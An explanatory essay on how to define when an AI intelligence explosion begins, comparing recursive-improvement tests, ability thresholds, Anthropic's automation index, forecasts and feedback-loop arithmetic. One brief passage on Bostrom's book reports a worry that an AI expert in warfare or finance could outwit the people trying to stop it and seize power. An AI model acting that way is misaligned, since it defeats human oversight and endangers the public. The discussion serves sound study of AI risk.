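Some researchers think that even the loop does not exist yet. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that no AI system has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people. He says that experiments designed to produce it yielded modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people came up with every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. He also notes that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points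 in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This last argument is weak because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, whatever is happening in AI research.

His point about autonomy is better, but Tyler could accept it without changing his view, since he never required machines to work alone. Altman could accept it too, because he wrote only of a larval version. These writers agree on many of the facts but disagree about how much machines must do by themselves before the process counts as an explosion.

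### What would make a search engine count

Yudkowsky answers Tyler's problem by counting an improvement only if it also makes the system better at improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace this condition to his writings of 2001 and 2007. For example, a student who learns more French vocabulary gets better at French. If she finds a better way to memorise, she will also learn the next thousand words faster, and perhaps find a still better way to memorise.

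An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster, can work on its own code, but that is not enough to pass this test. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a compiler that might become 20% more efficient the first time, another 3% the second, and then be unable to improve itself further. Usually the faster compiler makes the same changes in less time. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that normally runs out of time, so that extra speed lets it find more improvements. If it gained 20% in the first round and each later gain were a fifth of the one before, the total would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceed 25%.

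EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It worked from rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and it also had rules for inventing and changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a person before. Yet its changes to itself led to too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat removed bad rules by hand. Yudkowsky considers EURISKO more recursive than human beings or natural selection. If he is right, a system can pass his test and still stall, because the test depends on the kind of improvement, not the amount.

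Yampolskiy's scale has three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement** makes a program better at its work, usually by adjusting it within a fixed general method. The easy gains come first and the rest get smaller.
- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the system better at getting better. It can replace its whole method with a different one, and do so repeatedly.

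His top level is stricter than Yudkowsky's test. He says that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow over time. This makes a strong loop part of the definition, so nobody could call a system recursive until its gains had continued for some time. He knew of no such software in 2015. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same three levels, write that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third, and they place virtually all current language models and agents on the second.

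Yampolskiy also excludes a computer that buys more memory of the kind it already has, because it will run faster but be no better at improving itself. To count, it would have to engineer a better kind of memory.

Ord deliberately goes to the other extreme. He includes cases where people do almost all of the work, and he counts both AI systems that edit their own files and those that help to build entirely new systems. His early examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a faster way of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that such networks depend on. He does, however, require the AI to contribute to AI research and development.

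#### Where the "self" ends

All of these tests assume that we can identify which system is supposed to be improving. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In his view, deciding what counts as part of a system and what lies outside it gives a clearer idea of its abilities. A system needs a signal to distinguish improvements from mistakes, and that signal may come from outside it. A search engine gets its signal from users' clicks, and an agent that speeds up code gets it from a timer that people chose.

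Yampolskiy notes that if a program replaces most of its own code in each generation, little of the original is left after a few rounds, so it is unclear what has improved "itself". He suggests that RSI could stand for "recursive source-code improvement", which would avoid the question. He is also unsure whether Tyler's partnership of people and machines counts as self-improvement. Scientists who use ever better software to build better AI might form a hybrid self-improving system, but he says that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" because the scientists themselves stay the same. He still classifies such work as "indirect" recursive improvement.

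The table shows how these tests apply to the systems described earlier and to a laboratory such as Anthropic. The "self" includes a laboratory's staff only where noted.

| Case | What does the improving, and what improves | Does the capacity to improve grow? | Level on the three-level scale | Within the widest usage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click-trained ranking | Training software uses clicks to improve a ranking model | No | Self-improvement | Probably not |
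| Automated model design | Design software improves other networks | Hardly | Self-improvement | Yes |
| Agents that rewrite a recommender | Agents running on a language model improve a recommender | In part | Self-improvement | Yes |
| A model that speeds up its own training | A language model improves the training of its successors | Yes, slightly | Self-improvement so far | Yes |
| A laboratory whose models write most of its code | Staff and current models build the next models | Yes, by an uncertain amount | Indirect recursive improvement, if the staff count | Yes |

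A search engine that learns from clicks fails the narrow test because the way it learns doesn't change. Better rankings might attract more users and so more clicks, though the research on Bing suggests that this effect is limited. Even if the effect were strong, the engine would only be feeding more data into the same method, like the computer that buys more memory. The engine also does no AI research, so it seems to fall outside Ord's usage. It is part of a recursive system only in Tyler's sense, for example when a programmer uses it to look something up while building a better search engine.

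The search engine could come closer to recursive improvement if clicks also improved how it learns from clicks. Suppose it worked out from past visits how much a high position inflates a page's clicks, and corrected for this in every later round. It would then learn more from each click, so its capacity to improve would have grown. But once it had the right correction, it would gain nothing more this way. To be recursive in any interesting sense, it would have to keep finding better ways to learn, and its earlier discoveries would have to help it find them.

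For automated model design, Yampolskiy mentions Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimizes another. Google's AutoML learned from its scores to propose better networks, but those networks recognised pictures or did other jobs, and none took over the design work.

Whether YouTube's agents show a growing capacity for self-improvement depends on what counts as the self. The agents gave the recommender a better optimizer and made its training eight times as fast. If the self includes both the agents and the recommender, its capacity to improve has grown, because the recommender learns better from the same data and later experiments finish sooner. If the self is only the agents, much less has changed. Their journal of past results helps them, but the language model that generates their ideas is no better than before.

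AlphaEvolve passes the narrow test because Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models, but the effect is tiny. If each of ten successive models found another 1% saving, training time would fall by less than 10%. A search engine that made engineers 10% more productive might advance AI more, yet it would fail the test.

The laboratory is the hardest and most important case. Anthropic's models write most of its code, but this makes the company better able to improve them only if writing code was holding up the research. Salvaggio doubts that coding skill will carry over to everything else. Developers can train a model intensively on code because a computer can check the answers, but many other research tasks don't have answers that can be checked this way. He cites a small experiment from 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from then-unpublished papers by human researchers.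 The agents managed the engineering but were poor at using feedback and at recognising when an approach had failed.

According to Salvaggio, however, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI assistance accounted for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic and its models together pass the narrow test by a wider margin than anything else in the table. People still make up much of that system, so the result fits Tyler's partnership better than Good's machine.

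### Chollet's opposite conclusion

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, agrees with Tyler that self-improving systems have existed for a long time, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argues that such systems are all around us and do not explode. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

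Chollet thinks, as Tyler does, that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Civilisation uses these tools to make better ones, so the recursive loop "has been in action for a long time". Similarly, better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has more soldiers with whom to conquer further territory. Yet no army has conquered the whole world. As one part of a system improves, another starts to hold it back, or rivals react. In a podcast clip, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that recursive self-improvement is real but typically does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

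Chollet uses science as his main example because he thinks it may be the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientific knowledge makes better instruments and methods, and these produce more knowledge, but he sees no acceleration. In his judgment, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics is not advancing much faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, scientists need more years of training, and each masters a narrower field. He expects AI systems to join this process as one more set of tools, without changing its roughly steady pace much.

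Chollet also argues that a single AI system could not build a better one. No person can build an AI system alone, and it took billions of people, over thousands of years, to reach the point where anyone could try. An AI system somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore still depend on the rest of civilisation.

Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would wrongly rule out what AlphaGo Zero did. People spent centuries building up their knowledge of Go, and in 2017 the program surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. The example is a good answer to the claim that one system can never outdo what civilisation has accumulated. It is less convincing about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can tell at once who has won, whereas a research team may need months and a great deal of computing power to find out whether an idea works.

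Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially, citing the growth of the world economy. That is a fair reply to the general claim, but it doesn't settle whether science grows exponentially. He broadly agrees that science has recently made only steady progress, and he blames bureaucracy but gives little evidence. Chollet's measure of scientific progress is no firmer, since it depends on how important one thinks various discoveries were.

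The more serious reply is that people have improved their tools, knowledge and institutions, but have never rewritten the human brain. Yudkowsky has argued for years that the brain is the source of discovery, and that ours are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. The slow part of the system has therefore not sped up. This explains some of Chollet's examples rather well. Scientists need long training because every child starts from nothing, and they specialise because one brain cannot hold everything. An AI system can quickly copy what another has learned, and engineers can make it larger. If such systems did the thinking, at least some of the limits that Chollet describes would weaken.

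Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who can think a thousand times as fast but have to use ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might become 50 times as fast, since they would lose most of their advantage while waiting for experiments. The true figure could be far lower if experiments need as much computing power as many researchers believe. Still, Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI would be true only if there were almost no speedup.

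Douglas Engelbart's work on computer tools is consistent with both views. In 1962, he proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. His team later showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. This was the kind of loop Tyler describes, and the people in it were unusually able. But as Hanson recounts in his debate with Yudkowsky, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

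Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about why tools like the mouse did not let Engelbart's team race ahead. Hanson thinks that tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so no small team could have done it. He suspects that the same would be true of a small group of AI systems. Yudkowsky thinks that the feedback loop from using tools to inventing better ones was too weak. A mouse makes its user a little quicker at some tasks, but it does not improve the human mind that has to invent a better mouse. He says things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

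Neither explanation rules out the other, and Engelbart's team cannot show what would happen if the machines supplied the insights too. This is a problem for both Tyler and Chollet. Tyler expects a smooth handover because machines have taken over tasks gradually so far, while Chollet expects steady progress because science has progressed steadily so far. Both extrapolate from a period in which every loop had to pass through human minds, whose speed barely changed.

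## The view that it starts at a level of ability

If human minds have been the slow part of every loop so far, an obvious starting point is when a machine can first do what those minds do. Good chose a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Later writers have mostly chosen lower levels, from the abilities of an ordinary adult to those of a software engineer at an AI company. Like Good, they describe what a system must be able to do and date the start of the takeoff from the first system that can do it.

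The main attraction of this view is that forecasters can agree on the level years before any system reaches it, then test systems against it. If one person expects a coding system to reach the level in 2027 and another expects 2032, they can eventually find out who was right. Tyler's view gives them no such test, because almost any improving system already fits it.

Requiring a level of ability also excludes search engines. However much a search engine learns from clicks, it can't design a neural network or work out why a training run failed, so it comes before the starting point even if its improvement counts as recursive.

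### Levels that cover every kind of work

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts takeoff as starting when a system reaches what he calls the human baseline. This is the effective intellectual ability of a "representative human adult" who can use the information sources and technological aids "currently available in developed countries", a definition Robin Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Bostrom separately defines the crossover, the point after which the system's own work mainly drives its further improvement.

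The human baseline includes technological aids such as search engines, so a machine that looks things up only as well as a person with a search engine has no advantage. These aids have improved since 2014 and now include language models. If the baseline rises with them, a machine can hardly exceed it, because people can use that same machine as an aid. Anyone testing whether a machine has reached the baseline therefore has to fix the baseline at some date.

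A more serious difficulty is that a representative adult can't do AI research. A machine of exactly that ability could hold a conversation and fill in most forms, but it could not improve a neural network. It might learn how, and a thousand copies could learn at once. In that case, the start of an explosion would depend more on how well the machine learns than on what it can do when it reaches the baseline.

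Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate instead of comparing a machine with a person. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. A shorter piece on the same research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, specifies that AI must do the tasks as well as a human professional. Several systems working together can meet the threshold.

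Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, or in 2022 in one summary of the report. Suppose, for simplicity, that value means pay, and that employers pay $10 trillion a year for cognitive work, including $1.5 trillion for customer service and $0.5 trillion for translation. AI that could take over only those two jobs would reach the 20% level. Solving a puzzle that nobody gets paid to solve would not raise the AI's percentage, however hard the puzzle was.

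Fixing the weights at a past year matters because people pay less for a task once machines do it cheaply. With current weights, translation might shrink from 5% of the total to 1% after AI took it over, which would make AI's share of all tasks appear to fall.

The 20% refers to what AI could readily do, so the takeoff may start well before employers hand the work over. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do everything would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do the first 20%. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling the efficiency of training counts the same as doubling the number of chips. He interpolated to estimate the requirements for the levels in between. His model can therefore include the help AI gives to research before it can do everything, and that help brings the end of the takeoff closer.

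AI may well have passed the 20% level by late 2026, but proving it would require listing the cognitive tasks in the economy, putting a value on each, and judging whether AI could easily take it over. The 100% level is easier to rule out, because that takes only one paid task that professionals can do and no AI system can.

### Levels that cover only AI research

If the worry is that AI will build better AI, the most relevant job is AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider systems that can fully automate every task in AI research and development. They suggest imagining AI that could replace any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. Such systems could create their own successors without human researchers, even if they were bad at other jobs.

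An ability of this kind might at first take too much computing power to matter much. Eth and Davidson say that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. In 2025, they estimated that the efficiency of running AI models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold disadvantage would take five years to disappear. They expect it to take less time, since progress would probably be faster by then, but there could still be a noticeable delay between the first system that can do all the research and a large increase in the amount of research.

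*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, starts its takeoff earlier, when AI can do all the coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe this takeoff as running from full coding automation to superintelligence. The starting milestone is the superhuman coder, roughly a system that can do the coding of the best engineers in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It must be able to carry out experiments, though people may still decide which ones are worth running.

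The project's later forecasts use a different milestone, the automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company might make that choice even if AI couldn't do every coding task, for example if its researchers could handle the few faults that its engineers could fix but the AI couldn't. The definition combines ability, speed and cost in a single choice. But a company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so outsiders have to guess which it would prefer.

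*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for a superhuman AI researcher. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

### When forecasters expect these milestones

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had kept up the fast growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, METR's measure of progress. He had also thought that an automated coder would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. The definition of the automated coder had not changed, so it evidently did not specify which test result would show that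 a system met it.

The forecasters recognised this problem. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length would. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies and extrapolate from that. Their method tracks the speedup minus one, so if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the value is 0.5. Three doublings bring it to 4, which means engineers are five times as fast as they would be without AI. They also tried using AI companies' revenue. With these changes, their expected dates became slightly earlier.

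The dates moved much further in November, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. An automated coder should arrive no later than a superhuman researcher, since a company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its engineers too. April's median of mid-2028 for the coder is therefore out of date. The forecasters published the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

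The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also complains that people in these debates often give dates for different milestones.

Naam objects to the task-length measurements behind many of the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On real work, AI could complete only much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggested. Inside OpenAI, the length of the tasks it could complete at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to doubt any date that relies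 on task length. It has less bearing on the November forecasts, which respond to METR's findings about Anthropic. Naam largely leaves Anthropic out because it has not published comparable data, and its staff could be getting a different amount of help from AI than OpenAI's.

### How close AI research was to automation in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, which is a goal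 rather than a forecast, is March 2028. The AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman one before then.

The intern is below Eth and Davidson's level by definition, because people have to divide the research into clearly defined tasks for it. It could also be an automated coder, since an automated coder doesn't have to choose the research.

#### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has published a more detailed measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of research task on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the scale's upper levels. By August 2026, Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, which left less than 10% for the other levels combined.

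| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people | None of the measured work |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
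| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from no involvement to more limited help | Less than 10% |

The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. Claude did not necessarily become many times more capable in the six months that followed. If it could already almost lead a large number of tasks in February, a moderate improvement could have been enough for it to lead them all. The tasks that Claude doesn't yet lead may also be much harder, so 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic is about a quarter of the way to full automation.

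To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

Anthropic's own models therefore did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude is equally lenient in rating each month's work, the rise in its share could be roughly right even if 26% is too high. Having independent people check a sample of the ratings would be more useful than another round of ratings by Claude.

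The index also measures who does the work now, which can differ from what AI could do. Researchers may keep a task because they enjoy it or don't trust the model with it. They may also run more of the experiments that Claude can lead if those become easy to run, which would raise Claude's share in a plain count of tasks even if its abilities hadn't improved.

#### The rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the small experiment that Salvaggio cites, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is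 receiving data unlike what it was built for.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

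The agents did all the engineering without help from people, except with a fault in the software they ran on. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. In a survey before the experiment, nine out of eleven of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or chosen by hand, and gave up on them too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then decided to write a paper arguing that nothing would work. It kept to that plan even though it had about 110 hours left.

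AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human authors did. The agents' own reviewer accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

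Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, grader bias would not explain why an agent ignored days of remaining time, or why both papers broke the conference's page limit. The results give fairly strong evidence that these agents could not yet replace the researchers who wrote the original papers.

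They are weaker evidence about the best systems of late 2026. OpenAI has released GPT-6 since then, and Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited the public version's ability to do advanced AI research. This is a problem for a starting point that is supposed to be testable, because outsiders may be testing a weakened model while the company uses the full one. Georgetown University's research centre CSET warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

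However, Anthropic's own account is consistent with the experiment on the main point. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them at using judgment to choose goals. This evidence suggests that AI was much closer to automating the coding in AI research than the research as a whole.

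### Strong in one task and weak in the next

An agent that can repair a cluster of crashing machines but can't keep a paper to nine pages has no single level of ability. Tyler's objection to "roughly human-level" AI therefore applies to the human baseline too. The starting date of the explosion also depends on whether a system must reach the baseline on average or on every ability.

Davidson's method works better here because it counts tasks one by one. But the first 20% of tasks might be customer service and translation, and automating those would barely affect AI research. The 100% level can come too late, because AI must do every task well to reach it. If AI could do all the research at an AI company but was still worse than professionals at comforting bereaved families, it would not have reached 100%, even if research was moving at ten times its old pace.

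A reader made a similar point in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggesting that a takeoff might not involve general intelligence at all. An AI might only need to be extremely good in one critical area, such as warfare or finance, and able to outwit the people who tried to stop it. This worry is about AI seizing power, which need not involve faster AI research, but it is another reason why a test that covers every ability could come too late.

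Supporters of the ability view can reply that the test should cover only AI research. This removes most of the difficulty, because the test can then leave out skills such as translating and comforting people, which contribute little to building the next model. Researchers can also test the remaining skills on real work, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

AI's abilities remain somewhat uneven even within AI research, which consists of many jobs. Anthropic's index sorts these into 378 categories at its most detailed level, and Claude leads the work in some while people direct it closely in others. The comparisons in the AI Futures definitions account for this rather well, since a company choosing between its engineers and its AI would weigh the strengths of each against their weaknesses. Eth and Davidson's level doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses, because it requires AI to do every task.

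It is also hard to know which research skills matter most. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research like theirs, and how much consists of steadily improving a measurable score, which agents already do well. If most progress comes from improving scores, AI that would fail as an independent scientist could still be enough to start an explosion, and a test of open-ended research would miss it.

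### Progress that speeds up before the milestone

Restricting the test to AI research does not answer another objection, that AI may greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. Eth and Davidson expect this themselves. They think developers will almost certainly create systems that can automate most AI research tasks before any that can automate all of them. The alternative would be a sudden jump from systems that help a little to systems that do everything. Once most tasks were automated, people could spend their time on the rest.

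In the earlier example of a round that needs 100 hours of human work, machines brought a ninefold speedup by taking over the first 90 hours. If the takeoff is defined as starting at full automation, this entire speedup comes before it. If Anthropic or a government had decided to act only at full automation, it would still be waiting after the ninefold speedup.

METR (2026) raised this objection in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Among other criticisms, METR said that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR had evidence of this kind of acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though AI couldn't yet make the most important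 contributions to training models on its own.

One response is to choose a lower level. The automated coder leaves out choosing what to research, and Davidson's 20% leaves out most tasks. The level could also be a similar share of AI research, but a list of tasks gives no reason to prefer one percentage to another. Takeoff had already started at Anthropic by August 2026 if it starts when AI leads 20% of the research, but not if it starts at 50%. To choose between these percentages, we would need to know how much AI has to do before its contributions start to change the course of later progress.

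## The view that it starts when the loop can sustain itself

Some researchers put the start of an intelligence explosion at the point where the feedback loop can sustain itself, whatever the AI systems in it can do by then. Before that point, each improvement leads to a smaller one in the next round and the effect of any advance fades, whereas after it each improvement leads to a larger one and the advances keep growing. These researchers use this point because it is a natural dividing line, while a list of tasks gives no reason to prefer 20% to 50%.

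Burtsev makes this case most directly. He describes the loop with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his model, a loop can become self-amplifying at different levels of ability. For example, two companies could have equally good models, but only one might have a self-amplifying loop, because it has enough spare computing power to test its models' ideas while the other has a long queue of ideas to test.

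On this view, fully automating AI research and starting an explosion are separate events. Eth and Davidson discuss the hypothesis that AI able to do all the research would set off a runaway loop, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, progress will keep slowing even when machines do all the research. A loop might also become self-sustaining while people still do some of the work, as long as their part doesn't delay the rest.

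### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats how fast a system improves as the effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it does more of the work itself, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, its own work becomes the main source of further improvement.

The crossover matters because, after it, improving the system adds much more to the total effort. Say that people contribute 100 units of effort a year and the system contributes 20. If the system doubles its contribution, the total rises by 17%, from 120 to 140. Once the system contributes 400 units, doubling its contribution raises the total by 80%, from 500 to 900.

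Whether progress speeds up still depends on how much harder the system becomes to improve. If it becomes twice as hard to improve each time it doubles its contribution, progress will be 10% slower than before despite 80% more effort. A system can therefore be past the crossover, doing most of the work of improving itself, while its progress is slowing down.

The crossover is also hard to date when people and AI work together. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, AI is responsible for 0.8 out of every 2 units of progress, or 40%, which would put Anthropic a little short of the crossover. But a researcher might test ten times as many ideas with Claude's help as she could alone, when Claude alone would have picked the wrong ones.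 Almost none of that gain would have happened without both of them, so any split is somewhat arbitrary.

### The comparison with a chain reaction

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. At a factor of 0.99, a thousand splits fall to about 366 after a hundred generations. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700. After a thousand generations, the first reaction has died out and the second has reached 21 million splits per generation.

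The two lumps of uranium could be almost identical, and nuclei split the same way in both. The lumps differ only in how many more splits each one causes. Similarly, an AI system just past the dividing line might be barely better at research than one just short of it, and a test of its abilities would not show which side it was on.

For AI, the strength of the loop plays the part of the multiplication factor. It is a simple version of what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. Let g stand for this strength. If people improve a system by one unit, the loop adds g units in the next round, g² in the round after that, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

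1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At a strength of 0.1, the total is about 1.1 times the first push. At 0.5 it is twice the first push, and at 0.9 it is ten times. At exactly 1, every round adds as much as the first push, so the gains continue at a steady pace with no further help. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

A search engine can improve itself for decades without exploding if each improvement leads to a smaller one. Suppose its engineers improve the results by one unit. This attracts more users, whose clicks improve the results by another 0.1 units. That improvement attracts a few more users, whose clicks add 0.01 units, and so on, for a total of about 1.11 units. The loop adds only 11% to what the engineers did, so the search engine needs further outside input, such as new designs, to keep getting better. The loop may add even less for a large search engine, since extra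 clicks bring diminishing returns.

By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's crossover can come well before the dividing line. At a strength of 0.5, each unit of improvement by people leads to one further unit from the loop, so the system contributes half of the total. Between 0.5 and 1, the loop is past the crossover, but progress still fades if people stop contributing.

#### How long each round takes

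The comparison with uranium is misleading about speed. In a nuclear weapon, many generations pass within a millionth of a second, so a factor slightly above 1 makes an enormous difference almost at once. If an AI developer's generation time is three months, ten rounds take two and a half years. Over ten rounds, counting the first push, a loop with a strength of 0.95 turns one unit of improvement into about 8 units, while a loop with a strength of 1.05 turns it into about 12.6. That gap is noticeable but small enough to be lost in the noise of real measurements, so although the dividing line is sharp in theory, it can be hard to tell after only a few rounds which side a loop is on.

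Generation time and strength can change independently. YouTube's agents, for example, shortened part of their own generation time, but this doesn't mean that each improvement led to a larger one. With a strength of 1.2, the gain per round grows about sixfold in ten rounds. That takes two and a half years if each round lasts three months, or ten weeks if each lasts a week. With a strength of 0.8, shorter rounds only make the gains fade sooner.

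### Self-sustaining and faster than exponential

The sum above uses a "unit of improvement" without defining it, and the choice of unit changes what a strength of 1 means. Suppose a system with an ability of 100 gains 10 points every round. Its gains are constant in points but shrink as percentages, from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. If it instead improves by 10% every round, it goes from 100 to 110, then 121, then 133, so its gains in points keep growing. A strength of 1 therefore means linear growth if the unit is a point, but exponential growth if the unit is a percentage.

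Economists usually avoid this ambiguity by writing the growth of ability as an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the system's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how the pace changes as ability grows. If r is 2, for example, doubling the system's ability makes it rise four times as fast.

| Value of r | How ability grows | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
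| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Ever more slowly | More than twice as long |
| 0 | In a straight line | Twice as long |
| Between 0 and 1 | By more each year, but by a falling percentage | Longer, but less than twice as long |
| 1 | Exponentially | The same |
| Above 1 | Faster than exponentially | Shorter |

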